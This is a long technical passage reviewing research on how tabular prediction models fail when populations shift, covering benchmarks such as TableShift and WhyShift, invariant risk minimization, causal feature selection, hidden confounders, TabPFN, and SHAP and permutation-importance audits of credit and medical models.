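Credit scoring formulas are trade secrets. The Federal Reserve economists built their own model because they knew of no commercial one whose formula, training data and borrower demographics were all available to them. American law also forbids lenders to collect details such as race on applications for most non-mortgage loans, so many lenders lack the data to check whether a model fails for a particular group.

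Federal guidance requires banks to monitor their models and investigate when performance deteriorates, but it doesn't require them to publish the results. Publishing them would show competitors and applicants which features a bank's model uses, and might invite questions about loans the bank had refused or mispriced. Failures can also take years to detect. If a model predicts default within 24 months, the lender may have changed its products and its model by the time a failure is clear. Researchers therefore often depend on public data, such as the LendingClub loans or the home-equity loans in benchmarks.

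According to Rajan and colleagues, the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's publicly corrected a default model in November 2007. It reduced the model's reliance on the FICO score and raised predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%. An index tied to the top-rated subprime securities had been falling since July.

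## Benchmarks that train on one population and test on another

Researchers can use public data to train a model on one population, such as the residents of one state, and test it on another. Anyone can rerun these tests, so researchers can use them to compare many methods, including some designed to ignore spurious features.

### Fifteen tasks with a gap

Gardner and colleagues built TableShift from public data on health, finance, education and politics. It has 15 tasks, each with a yes-or-no outcome and two populations. They compared 19 methods, including gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and several kinds of training meant to make models more robust. For each method they tried 100 settings, kept the one that did best on held-out people from the training population, then tested it on the new population.

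The table shows the shift gap of the best gradient-boosted trees on nine of the tasks.

| What the model predicts | What separates the two populations | Shift gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a student answers the next question correctly | School | −34.5 |
| Repayment of a home-equity credit line | Another company's estimate of the borrower's risk | −22.6 |
| Public health insurance among people on low incomes | Disability | −14.5 |
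| A low completion rate at a college | Type of college | −11.2 |
| Death in hospital after admission to intensive care | Type of insurance | −6.3 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | −6.1 |
| Readmission of patients with diabetes | Where the patient was admitted from | −5.9 |
| Diabetes | Race | −4.5 |
| Income of at least $56,000 | Region | −1.3 |

On the other six tasks, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 5.1 points. No method consistently did better than ordinary gradient-boosted trees on the new populations.

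Gardner and colleagues included only tasks in TableShift on which well-tuned models had a statistically significant performance gap between the training and test populations. TableShift therefore can't show how often models fail on new populations, unlike the scan of insurance claims, which also counted tasks that had not shifted.

### Lower accuracy without a faulty feature

A large gap doesn't have to come from a spurious feature. Across the tasks and methods, accuracy on the training population and the change in how often the outcome occurred together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on the new populations. The four tasks with the largest gaps were also the four where the outcome's frequency changed most.

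Accuracy depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose a model flags 30% of people who will have the outcome and 2% of those who won't. If 10% of people have the outcome, the model classifies 91% of people correctly. If 40% have it, the model classifies only 71% correctly, even though it ranks people as well as before.

The home-equity task splits borrowers by an estimate of their risk, so the two groups are very likely to repay at different rates. The fall of 22.6 points is therefore weak evidence that any feature misled the model.

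But the 99% figure doesn't rule out the features as a cause either, because a changed relation between features and outcome can itself make the outcome more or less common. Defaults on subprime mortgages, for example, rose partly for this reason. In such a case, the change in outcome frequency would account for much of the lost accuracy without revealing its cause. The figure is also based on only 15 changes in outcome frequency, one per task, since every method tested on a task faces the same change. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the size of the gap and their measures of covariate shift and concept shift, but they regard that analysis as exploratory.

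### How often the relation changes

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to divide each fall in accuracy on a new population into a part due to covariate shift (a change in the mix of cases) and a part due to concept shift (a change in the outcome rate among cases with the same features). Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses data on census respondents, taxi trips and traffic accidents, and mostly compares different states or cities.

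To do this, they estimated how common each combination of feature values was in the training population, p(x), and in the new population, q(x). They then reweighted both populations to a shared mix:

s(x) ∝ p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

A combination of feature values that is absent from either population gets no weight. Once both populations have the same mix of feature values, any remaining difference in the model's error must come from a changed relation between the features and the outcome. The rest of the fall in performance comes from the changed mix.

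| Populations and task | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² between accuracy in the two populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| California to Puerto Rico, income | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii, moving house | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| New York to Bogotá, taxi trips | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana, public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| California to Oregon, traffic accidents | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
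| 2010 to 2017, public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Mostly younger to mostly older Californians, income | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers constructed the last comparison to get an example of covariate shift, because concept shift dominated the natural comparisons between places. Among 169 pairs of populations between which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, concept shift accounted for over half of the fall in 87%. (The paper's introduction gives 80%.)

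The last column shows how well a model's accuracy in the training population predicts its accuracy in the new one, across 22 methods with 200 settings each. When concept shift dominates, the most accurate model in the training population may be a poor choice for the new one. TableShift reports a more reassuring correlation of 0.81 between the two accuracies, but that figure pools 15 tasks. Some tasks are easier than others in both populations, which can raise the pooled correlation. Comparisons within a task are more useful to a developer choosing a model for one task.

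Concept shift can occur even when a model relies only on relevant features. Between California and Puerto Rico, the relation between features and income changed most for people with college degrees in jobs such as management and education. A degree and an occupation affect pay in both places, but the job markets differ, and the data has no column describing that difference. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features of this kind explain why concept shift is so common in tabular data. A photograph, by contrast, usually contains nearly everything needed to recognize the object in it.

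When the missing feature differs between places, the training data may contain little information about the new population. Liu and colleagues found that even a small sample from the new population with known outcomes was very useful.

### Training for relations that hold everywhere

Some researchers propose using only features that cause the outcome. Smoking should damage lungs in every city, but what a test order indicates about a patient depends on local habits. When the causes are uncertain, a developer with data from several sites can look for relations that are the same at all of them.

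Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this second idea into a training method. They point out that developers who pool and shuffle their data throw away the evidence about which relations vary between sites. Their main example has three quantities. In medical terms, X₁ could be a patient's exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of the disease that it causes, and X₂ a blood marker that rises with the disease:

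X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The variance σ² is 10 at one clinic and 20 at another. A linear regression would learn these weights:

| Features in the model | First clinic (σ² = 10) | Second clinic (σ² = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure only | 1 | 1 |
| Marker only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Both | Exposure 0.09, marker 0.91 | Exposure 0.05, marker 0.95 |

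Only the model that uses exposure alone has the same weight at both clinics, but the marker predicts severity much better. At the first clinic, the average squared error is 10 with exposure alone and 0.9 with both features, so ordinary training will rely mostly on the marker. Suppose a third clinic, also with σ² = 10, doesn't measure the marker and records it as zero. The first clinic's two-feature model has an average squared error of 18 there, while the exposure-only model's error is still 10.

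Invariant risk minimization splits a model into Φ, which turns the features into a summary, and w, which turns the summary into a prediction. If Rₑ is the average error at site e, the aim is to

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that no other w would give a lower error at any site.

With the usual measures of error, this means that patients with the same summary must have the same average outcome at every training site. The problem is hard to solve exactly, because each change to Φ also changes the best w at every site. The practical version therefore fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

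minimize Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

The slope shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error at that site. A model that uses only the marker, with a weight of 0.96, receives a penalty because a smaller weight would reduce the error at the first clinic and a larger one would reduce it at the second. The exposure model receives no penalty. A larger λ makes the penalty count for more relative to accuracy.

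This method can detect only relations that vary between the training sites. If σ² were 10 at both clinics, the marker would have the same weight at both, and the method would keep it.

A related approach trains the model to minimize its error at the site where that error is largest. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to giving some sites more weight than others, so in their example the model would still rely on the marker.

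On real tabular data, such methods have rarely helped. In TableShift, invariant risk minimization and the other robust methods tended to shrink the accuracy gap between populations by lowering accuracy on the training population, not by raising it on the new one. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised 2025), an expanded version of the WhyShift study, compared 45 methods on 172 pairs of populations and found that methods designed for the worst case did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and its settings mattered more than how the researchers defined the worst case.

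### Causes against all available features

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the causal remedy more directly by choosing features by hand. They used every TableShift task except the home-equity loans and added one on poverty and one on the use of health care, making 16 in all. They made two lists of features for each task, based on published research and a medical practitioner's advice. The short list contained "causal" features, which almost certainly affect the outcome and are unlikely to be affected by it. The longer list, of "arguably causal" features, also included those that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may affect them too.

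The researchers classed four of the diabetes task's 25 features as causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. They classed obesity as only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can lead to weight gain, and high blood pressure as anti-causal, meaning that it is an effect of diabetes.

On all 16 tasks, models with every available feature were the most accurate on both the training population and the new one, apart from differences within the margin of error. They also had a significantly smaller shift gap than the causal models on seven tasks. The causal models had the smaller gap only when predicting deaths in hospital, where they predicted the more common outcome for essentially everyone.

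The causal models did much the same on seven of the tasks, which weakens the comparison, because a model with almost no predictive power can't be used to tell whether its features transfer well. For deaths in hospital, the short list contained 5 of 7,491 features. The longer list contained 1,445, so it gives a fairer test. On 15 of the 16 tasks, models using the longer list had about the same gap as models using all the features, so dropping the features with no plausible causal role did not make them more robust.

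In all five tasks that had features caused by the outcome, adding them to the causal features also improved accuracy on the new population. This was true even though, by themselves, these features predicted nothing on the training population and did extremely badly on the new population in two of the tasks.

Eight tasks had enough training sites to use invariant risk minimization and four related methods, but none of the five methods did better than ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Algorithms designed to find causes in data rarely found any, and one classified the number of weeks a person had worked as a cause of unemployment.

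The main result held when Nastl and Hardt used balanced accuracy, so the changes in outcome frequency that complicate TableShift are unlikely to explain it. They also tried 500 random sets of features for each task. Only a few did significantly better than the full set, all in the task about students' answers. Those sets all left out the skill that a question tests, such as rounding, so removing a feature that clearly affects whether a student answers correctly had improved accuracy at new schools.

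These results don't contradict the theory behind the causal remedy. The theory guarantees that the remedy has the lowest worst-case error when the features can change by any amount, provided that the data includes every direct cause of the outcome and that the causes work the same way everywhere. Nastl and Hardt think real tabular data rarely meets those conditions. They also support using all the features because, if two populations differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best possible classifier for one is also the best for the other.

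They name two problems where causal methods might still help: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting hospital deaths across the software change in Boston. Both involve a known change in how patients are treated or their data is recorded, whereas most of the 16 tasks compare regions or groups of people.

### A cause that nobody recorded

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes Nastl and Hardt's result to hidden confounding. A hidden confounder is an unrecorded variable that affects both a feature and the outcome. If it becomes more or less common, the association between the feature and the outcome changes, even if the feature is a cause of the outcome. A feature that does not cause the outcome can then improve predictions by providing information about the confounder.

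Suppose a model predicts lung disease from people's jobs, and nobody records smoking. In every town, workers in dusty jobs have a 6% risk if they don't smoke and a 16% risk if they do. In town A, where the developers train the model, 60% of these workers smoke, a higher share than in other jobs. The model learns a risk of 12% for dusty jobs, part of which is due to smoking. In town B only 10% of these workers smoke, so their actual risk is 7%, although dust is just as harmful there.

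The developers now add stained teeth, which don't cause lung disease, as an input to the model. In towns A and B, 80% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have them. The model learns from town A that workers in dusty jobs have a risk of 15.6% with stained teeth and 8.4% without. Few workers in town B have stained teeth, so the model's average prediction there is now lower and closer to the truth. Town C has as few smokers as town B, but its water stains the teeth of half the non-smokers.

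| Workers in dusty jobs | Town A | Town B | Town C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Stained teeth | 50% | 12.5% | 53% |
| Actual risk | 12% | 7% | 7% |
| Average prediction from job | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Average prediction from job and teeth | 12% | 9.3% | 12.2% |

Stained teeth are a useful feature in town B but a misleading one in town C. A developer can expect a feature to be useful in a new population if its link to the hidden cause will hold there, and misleading otherwise.

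Reddy and colleagues simulated a more extreme case, in which the outcome rises with a feature within every population but a model trained on the pooled data learns that it falls. Invariant risk minimization and two other robust methods made the same mistake. Giving the model summary statistics for each population, such as the feature's average, corrected it. Adding a feature related to the hidden cause improved the predictions further. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation* (2024) applies a similar idea to census data, using a language model to encode each person's features and information about the place. The added information may make up for some missing variables.

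Reddy and colleagues also compared the lists of features on TableShift tasks. The table shows the average accuracy of gradient-boosted trees and invariant risk minimization (IRM).

| Method and features | Training population | New population | Shift gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | −11.3 |
| Trees, arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | −8.1 |
| Trees, all | 85.2% | 77.0% | −8.2 |
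| IRM, all | 71.2% | 64.9% | −6.3 |

Most of the improvement on the new populations comes from moving to the longer list of causes. Adding the remaining features raises accuracy by only 0.3 points, so these averages are better evidence against a very strict choice of causes than in favour of features that cause nothing. IRM has the smallest gap but is 12 points less accurate than the trees on the new populations. (These results use randomly chosen settings, and careful tuning might help IRM.)

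The evidence that hidden confounders caused the gaps is indirect. Reddy and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest possible confounders, such as state policies that affect both household income and who receives food stamps. They also estimated concept shift as how much information the population adds about the outcome once the features are known. Their estimates are about 2 for seven of the eight tasks, but a yes-or-no outcome can't carry more than one bit of information, so the figures can't be correct as amounts. Concept shift can also occur without a confounder. For example, a state could change its rules on food stamps without affecting any of the recorded features.

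### Which features count as causes, and how far they shift

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, question whether Nastl and Hardt's lists contained the stable causes that the theory requires. For three tasks where using all features had the largest advantage, they compared the lists with Nastl and Hardt's own measurements of concept shift. Many of the features with the largest shifts were listed as causes, including place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulties with memory or sight in the public insurance task. Many unlisted features hardly shifted. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the lists were wrong or hidden confounders had disturbed the relations.

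This is a good objection to treating the result as a test of causal theory. The objection matters less to a developer, who would also have to choose causes from published research and expert advice, and could end up with a similar list and a similar loss of accuracy.

The lists of causes have some independent support. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) describes a program that learns rules by looking for relations that hold in two populations. When this program and an ordinary version each chose ten features, the program found more of the listed causes than the ordinary version on four of six datasets. This result doesn't show that its rules predict better in a new population.

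Machlanski and colleagues also argue that the natural shifts may have been too mild for causal models to gain an advantage. They simulated outcomes with the formula

y = a·x + s × (b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in the training data. (Since r helps to determine y in this formula, "non-causal" is only a label.) When s stayed at 1 in the test data, the model with all features did better. When s changed to −1, the model with only x did better.

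The formula also shows how large the shift has to be. Let the noise have variance 1 and b·r have variance v, and let x and r be unrelated. On the new population, the average squared error is

1 + (1 − s)² × v with all features, and

1 + s² × v with x alone.

The two errors are equal when s is one half, so in this setting leaving out the other features reduces the error only if they lose more than half of their effect. One of the few documented shifts that large is in the insurance claims, where the weight on heart failure changed sign within a year.

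### Planted features in pretrained models

By 2026, researchers were running similar tests on tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables. A user gives such a network rows with known outcomes, called the context, and it predicts the outcomes of new rows without further training. TabPFN's developers pretrained it on millions of artificial tables generated from models of cause and effect, so it might rely less on spurious features.

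Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, tested this by adding a spurious feature to four datasets. In the training data, this feature was a random number centred on 1 for people with the outcome and on 0 for everyone else. In the test data, they moved the centre for people with the outcome to −1. The table shows accuracy after that change.

| Dataset | TabPFN | Random forest | Logistic regression |
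|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 87% | 68% | 49% |
| Bank customers | 97% | 94% | 90% |
| Adult income | 75% | 77% | 74% |
| Law students | 21% | 56% | 19% |

They conclude that TabPFN is robust to spurious correlations, but it beat the random forest on only two of the four datasets, and one of those, a heart disease dataset, has just 303 patients. They attribute the collapse on the law data to severe imbalances in its outcomes and in groups such as race. The design of the test may also have contributed, because the change affects only people who have the outcome, so it does little damage where they are rare and a lot where they are the majority.

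Liu, Khalil and Goel also simulated biased data collection by removing 70% of the people in certain groups, such as women who work long hours, from the training data. On the adult income data, TabPFN lost five points of accuracy, the same as the random forest and three more than logistic regression, so causal pretraining did not visibly help it there.

*Entangled by Design* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) plants a spurious signal inside a measurement. In its example, a hospital's readings reflect both a patient's health and an offset from the equipment. Unrecorded patient characteristics affect both which ward patients go to and how well they recover, so the offset predicts recovery at that hospital but not at one with different equipment.

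For a simple linear model, Vlontzos and colleagues show that reliance on the offset, relative to reliance on health, is proportional to

(association of the offset with recovery) / (association of health with recovery).

More examples from the same hospital don't solve the problem. When the offset was a strong predictor, a larger context increased the relative reliance on it by up to 1.74 times, because the added examples gave stronger evidence of a pattern that was real at that hospital. TabPFN relied less on the offset than the linear model did in most simulations, but more in some of those with the strongest offsets.

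Swapping offsets between examples, so that they no longer predicted recovery, cut TabPFN's relative reliance on them by 98.8%. The data were simulated, and the researchers knew exactly which columns contained the offset. Measuring that reliance in real records would first require estimating which part of a reading comes from the equipment.

### Natural shifts and alarms

When researchers plant a spurious feature in the data, they know exactly what changed and can show that it caused the errors. But they also choose how strong the feature is and often completely reverse its correlation with the outcome, which favors any model that ignores it. Tests on naturally different populations measure a loss of performance that could occur in practice, but the mix of people, the outcome rate and unrecorded causes may all change together, which makes the cause of the loss harder to identify. A model that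 does well in one kind of test may therefore do badly in the other.

*Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models, including three tabular foundation models, on 142 datasets with tests that imitate how people would use each model. In some tasks, the test rows come from a later period than the training rows. In others, they come from groups, such as hospitals or countries, that don't appear in the training data. The foundation models did best on small datasets with random splits, and were competitive on later periods with up to 100,000 training rows. On new groups, they did worse than older tree-based models and neural networks. The comparison doesn't show which features caused the worse results.

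Ideally, a hospital would learn that a model is failing before patients' outcomes are known. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) propose an alarm called CALD, which uses some past cases with known outcomes and a batch of new cases without them. CALD briefly retrains the last part of the network to stay correct on the past cases while reversing its original predictions for the new ones. If the new cases resemble the old ones, these aims conflict and the error on the past cases stays high. If the new cases are very different, the network can reverse its predictions for them with little added error on the past cases. The alarm goes off when this error is unusually low compared with the errors CALD gets by repeating the procedure on many batches from the training population.

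On 14 datasets, CALD detected harmful shifts at least as well as 15 other methods and raised far fewer false alarms when a shift was harmless. But Nguyen and colleagues chose one setting for each dataset using data they knew had shifted, which a hospital couldn't do in advance. Their mathematical proof that the method works covers only very severe shifts, and its condition didn't hold on any of the ten datasets where they checked it.

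Every harmful shift remained harmful for a version of TabPFN pretrained on tables whose relations change over time, and performance got worse on three datasets.

Any alarm that doesn't use outcomes can detect only changes in the features. At the invented hospital B, 50% of patients have the test-order flag instead of 17%, which an alarm could detect. If hospital B instead ordered the test for a random 17% of its patients, the flag would be just as useless, but the new records would look the same as the old ones. Detecting the model's failure would then require the patients' outcomes.

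## What feature attribution computes and what it has exposed

A GAM has a curve for each feature that shows what the feature adds to a prediction. Gradient-boosted trees and neural networks have no such curves, and when one of these models loses accuracy in a new population, the drop alone doesn't show which feature is responsible. Feature attribution methods are ways to look for that feature by changing or withholding the model's inputs and recording how its output changes. The most common are permutation importance, LIME and SHAP.

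### Permutation importance and LIME

Permutation importance measures how much a trained model's performance depends on one feature. The developer tests the model on held-out data, shuffles that feature's column so that each person gets someone else's value, and tests the model again without retraining. The fall in performance is the feature's importance. At the invented hospital A, shuffling the test-order flag would lower the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, so the flag's importance is 0.35.

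The result can also be negative, meaning that shuffling a feature raised the score. *An explainable machine learning framework for cross-dataset chronic kidney disease risk prediction* reports how shuffling features changed the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. Shuffling the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, had the largest effect, but lowered the score by only 0.0041. Shuffling diastolic blood pressure raised the score by 0.0037, and shuffling creatinine also raised it. Effects this small may be due to chance. Laboratories also usually estimate GFR from creatinine, so shuffling one may have little effect because the other contains much of the same information.

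LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a single prediction. It creates many artificial patients by altering the real patient's values and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple model, usually linear, to these predictions, giving more weight to the artificial patients who most resemble the real one, and uses the simple model's coefficients as the explanation.

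The choice of artificial patients affects the result. Suppose a model's predicted risk is flat except for a jump at age 86, and the patient is 85. Age appears to matter a great deal if the artificial patients are between 84 and 87, but much less if they are between 60 and 100, because the same jump is then spread over 40 years and the slope is gentler. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, warns that explanations of this kind can be unstable.

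### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) also explains one prediction at a time. It divides the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction among the features, using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, which is the expected prediction when nothing is known about the patient. It then adds the patient's feature values one at a time and assigns each feature the resulting change in the expected prediction. That change can depend on the order in which the features are added, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders.

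Suppose a model's average predicted risk is 10%. The expected prediction is 15% if only the patient's age is known, 20% if only the blood pressure is known, and 35% if both are. If age is revealed first, it adds 5 percentage points and blood pressure adds 20. If blood pressure is revealed first, it adds 10 points and age adds 15. Averaged over the two orders, age adds 10 points and blood pressure adds 15, which together make up the 25 points between 10% and 35%.

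For p features, the attribution of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ over T of [ |T|! × (p − |T| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(T and j) − v(T) ].

T ranges over every set of features that excludes j, including the empty set, and |T| is the number of features in T. The value v(T) is the expected prediction when only the features in T are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in T come before j.

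With 46 features, the pneumonia data would require about 35 trillion such sets for each feature, so most software estimates SHAP values from a sample of them. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that calculates the values exactly and quickly for models made of decision trees. An older shortcut for trees considered only the order in which a tree uses the features, and it could lower a feature's attribution after the model was changed to rely on that feature more.

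For a linear model whose features are independent of one another, the formula reduces to

φⱼ = weight of j × (value of j − average of j).

Suppose that asthma has a weight of −0.6 in log-odds and 10% of patients have it. A patient with asthma gets an attribution of −0.6 × (1 − 0.1) = −0.54, which multiplies the odds of death by 0.58. A patient without asthma gets −0.6 × (0 − 0.1) = +0.06, because not having asthma makes the predicted risk slightly higher than average. (In a GAM without pair terms, SHAP gives the same numbers as the curves, provided that each curve averages zero.)

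Reports often rank features by the average size of their attributions, ignoring the sign. For asthma, this average is 0.1 × 0.54 + 0.9 × 0.06, or about 0.11. If half of the patients are men and being male has a weight of 0.3, the average for sex is 0.15. Sex therefore ranks above asthma, although its weight is half as large. Lundberg and colleagues recommend plotting every patient as a separate dot, so that rare but large effects remain visible.

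### When two features carry the same information

Suppose a model gives a weight of 1.0 to a flag that 10% of patients have. The attribution for a patient with the flag is 0.9. If the records contain an exact copy of the column under another name, training may split the weight evenly, giving 0.5 to each. The predictions don't change, but each column gets an attribution of 0.45 and looks half as important.

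Permutation importance can shrink even more. Under squared error, shuffling one of the two columns raises the error by only a quarter as much as shuffling the single column did, because the predictions change by half as much. A suspect feature can therefore drop down a ranking because the records store it several times. Adding up the copies' attributions, or shuffling the copies together, restores the full figure.

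Real features often overlap, though they are rarely exact copies. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* (Chunta, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts which patients having a heart scan will go on to invasive angiography, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart's arteries. When two features had a correlation above 0.85, the researchers dropped the one the model had used less. Even so, the lowest HDL cholesterol value on record and the value measured closest to the scan were both among the four most important features. HDL cholesterol may therefore matter more to the model than either feature's importance score suggests.

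When features overlap, SHAP can also fill in a withheld feature in two ways. It can take values from patients chosen at random, which breaks the correlations between features, or from patients who match the one being explained on the features already known, which preserves them. In the next example, a model uses only column A, with a weight of 1.0. Column B is an exact copy of A that the model ignores, and the patient has the flag that both columns record.

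| | Attribution of A | Attribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations broken | 0.90 | 0 |
| Correlations kept | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With correlations kept, B gets half the attribution because knowing B is enough to know A. Breaking the correlations shows which columns the model uses in its calculation, which a developer needs to know when deciding what to remove. Keeping them is more useful for finding out whether a credit score carries information about age, for example, because the attributions then show which facts about a person the prediction reflects.

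Keeping the correlations can make a harmless column look like a problem, as it does with B. Breaking them means running the model on impossible patients, such as someone in the pneumonia data who has asthma but a disease count of zero, even though the count includes asthma. The model's output for such a patient isn't based on any real cases. Lundberg and colleagues' software offers a version of each option, so two teams can get different SHAP values for the same model and patient.

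### Drug records, fall assessments and text fields

In *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management* (2024), Grout, Gupta and colleagues used American records on about 50 million patients. They trained neural networks to predict who would have a heart attack, or be first diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, hypertension or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, within three years. They calculated SHAP values for 5,000 patients per model and showed the top features to a clinician.

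For hypertension, the list included several blood pressure drugs. People who took them probably had hypertension already, but their records lacked the diagnosis code. The researchers had meant to exclude anyone with such a prescription and no diagnosis, but some remained in the data because of alternative spellings, coding errors and missing links between drugs and their categories. After the researchers removed these patients and retrained the model, its AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.922. The lower figure is probably more accurate, since the removed patients had been easy to classify. SHAP had exposed a fault in patient selection and a form of label leakage.

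A fall-risk assessment remained among the heart attack model's top predictors in the final results. Grout and colleagues suggest that it may have been a proxy for old age and frailty. The assessment is informative if staff assess only patients who look unsteady, but it would lose most of its value at a hospital that assesses everyone on admission, as the test-order flag did at hospital B. The study did not test this.

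The team trained a diabetes model on patients from outside Maryland and tested it on patients in Maryland. Its AUROC was 0.92 for patients outside the state and 0.83 for those in it. The Maryland records were much shorter, with an average of 287 entries compared with 521, and new diabetes was about twice as common there. The shorter records could explain much of the drop even if the model didn't rely on a misleading feature, and the team didn't trace the drop to one.

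A simpler leak appeared in a model that classified children's respiratory diseases using records from an Indian hospital. According to *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework for paediatric respiratory disease*, a column called RS had unusually high SHAP values because it contained phrases such as "wheeze present". The researchers excluded the column, but add that SHAP can't rule out other leaks or proxies.

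In these examples, someone still had to recognise that a feature was suspicious. Blood pressure drugs are easy to spot in a model that is supposed to find people without hypertension, but a fall-risk assessment could look like ordinary medical information.

### Surrogate markers in breast cancer

Shortcuts can also be seen in a model that had no other information to use. *Auditing shortcut learning and misclassification in artificial intelligence-based breast cancer genomic subtyping* (Borges, 2026) predicted the genetic subtype of 691 breast cancers. The subtypes come from a test of gene activity, but the model, a form of logistic regression, used only age, tumour stage and which of three receptors (oestrogen, progesterone and HER2) the tumour had.

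Borges approximated SHAP by changing one feature at a time for every patient and averaging the change in predicted probability. Switching HER2 from negative to positive raised the probability of the HER2-enriched subtype by 29 percentage points, and switching the progesterone receptor to positive lowered the probability of the basal-like subtype by 34 points. The oestrogen receptor and age had little effect. The resulting feature ranking closely matched that from standard SHAP values (rank correlation 0.91).

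Borges concludes that the model relied too heavily on surrogate markers instead of the tumour's genetics. But the model had no genetic data, so it could only use surrogates, and HER2 status is biologically related to the HER2-enriched subtype. The weak effect of the oestrogen receptor may also be misleading, because tumours with one hormone receptor often have the other, and most of their shared effect may have been attributed to the progesterone receptor. Borges didn't report how often the model was right or test it on other patients, so the audit shows which inputs the model used but not that using them was a mistake.

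The paper also suggests that a hospital could set up a warning that goes off whenever the effect of HER2 stays above 25 points. The effect was already 29 points in the data used to build this model, so the warning would have gone off from the start.

### A feature that came to increase the error

The strongest case comes from a model that predicted how long a patient would spend in the operating room. Lundberg and colleagues had records of 147,000 procedures from 2012 to 2016, with 2,185 features. They trained gradient-boosted trees on the first year, then simulated the hospital using the model over the next three years.

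Feature attribution can also divide a model's error, rather than its prediction, among the features. A feature gets a negative value if it reduced the error and a positive one if it increased it. To test this method, researchers deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 in the last third of the records. The swap was not visible in the total error, but the part attributed to room 6 changed abruptly.

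The method also uncovered two real problems. The error from the general anaesthesia feature spiked shortly after the training period, and the researchers traced this to a temporary configuration fault in the hospital's record system that nobody had noticed. The other problem developed slowly. Knowing that a patient had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, made the predictions more accurate at first, but it gradually became less useful and eventually made them worse. New technology and staffing had changed how long ablation, a treatment for the condition, took to perform.

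Like the heart failure weight in the insurance claims, this result comes close to fully demonstrating a spurious correlation, and here the researchers could also see the feature itself adding to the error. However, the evidence comes from later years at the same institution, not from a second one, and it measures the feature's share of the error rather than how accurate a model without the feature would have been.

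Dividing a model's error among its input features requires knowing the actual outcomes. A hospital knows by the end of the day how long an operation took, but a lender may wait years to learn which borrowers defaulted.

### Why a high attribution doesn't show that a feature still works

SHAP describes how a model uses a feature, and a model can keep using a feature that no longer predicts the outcome. At hospital A, the one-feature model predicts a 47% risk for patients with the test-order flag, and its average prediction is 10%, so the flag's attribution is +37 percentage points. With the same baseline, the attribution is also +37 points at hospital B, where the flag carries no information about risk. Both attributions correctly describe the model, which makes the same calculation at both hospitals.

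Permutation importance gives different results at the two hospitals because it uses outcomes. At B, the AUROC is 0.50 before and after shuffling, so the flag's importance has fallen from 0.35 to zero. *Machine Learning for the Prediction of Procedural Case Durations* explains that SHAP relates a feature to the prediction, while permutation importance relates it to a measure of performance. A hospital that knows its patients' outcomes could therefore compare permutation importance before and after a move or a change in practice. It would have to shuffle overlapping features together, or the comparison could miss one of them.

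SHAP values from a second hospital are weak evidence that the features a model relies on still predict the outcome there. Chunta and colleagues trained their angiography referral model on 8,823 patients in Calgary and tested it on 10,596 in Edmonton. They calculated SHAP values for the Edmonton patients to check whether the relationships it had learned carried over. Age, nitrate use and low HDL cholesterol again had the most influence on its predictions. But a fixed model tends to rank its features similarly wherever patients have similar values, even if those features no longer predict referral.

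The AUROC is better evidence, and it barely changed, from 0.698 in Calgary to 0.687 in Edmonton. So the feature seems to have transferred, even though it looked suspicious. Nitrates relieve chest pain, and Chunta and colleagues think a prescription may reflect a doctor's judgement of how serious the disease is, which the rest of the record may not capture. Alternatively, doctors in the two cities may prescribe nitrates and refer patients in similar ways, since 13.2% of patients went on to angiography in Calgary and 12.0% in Edmonton.

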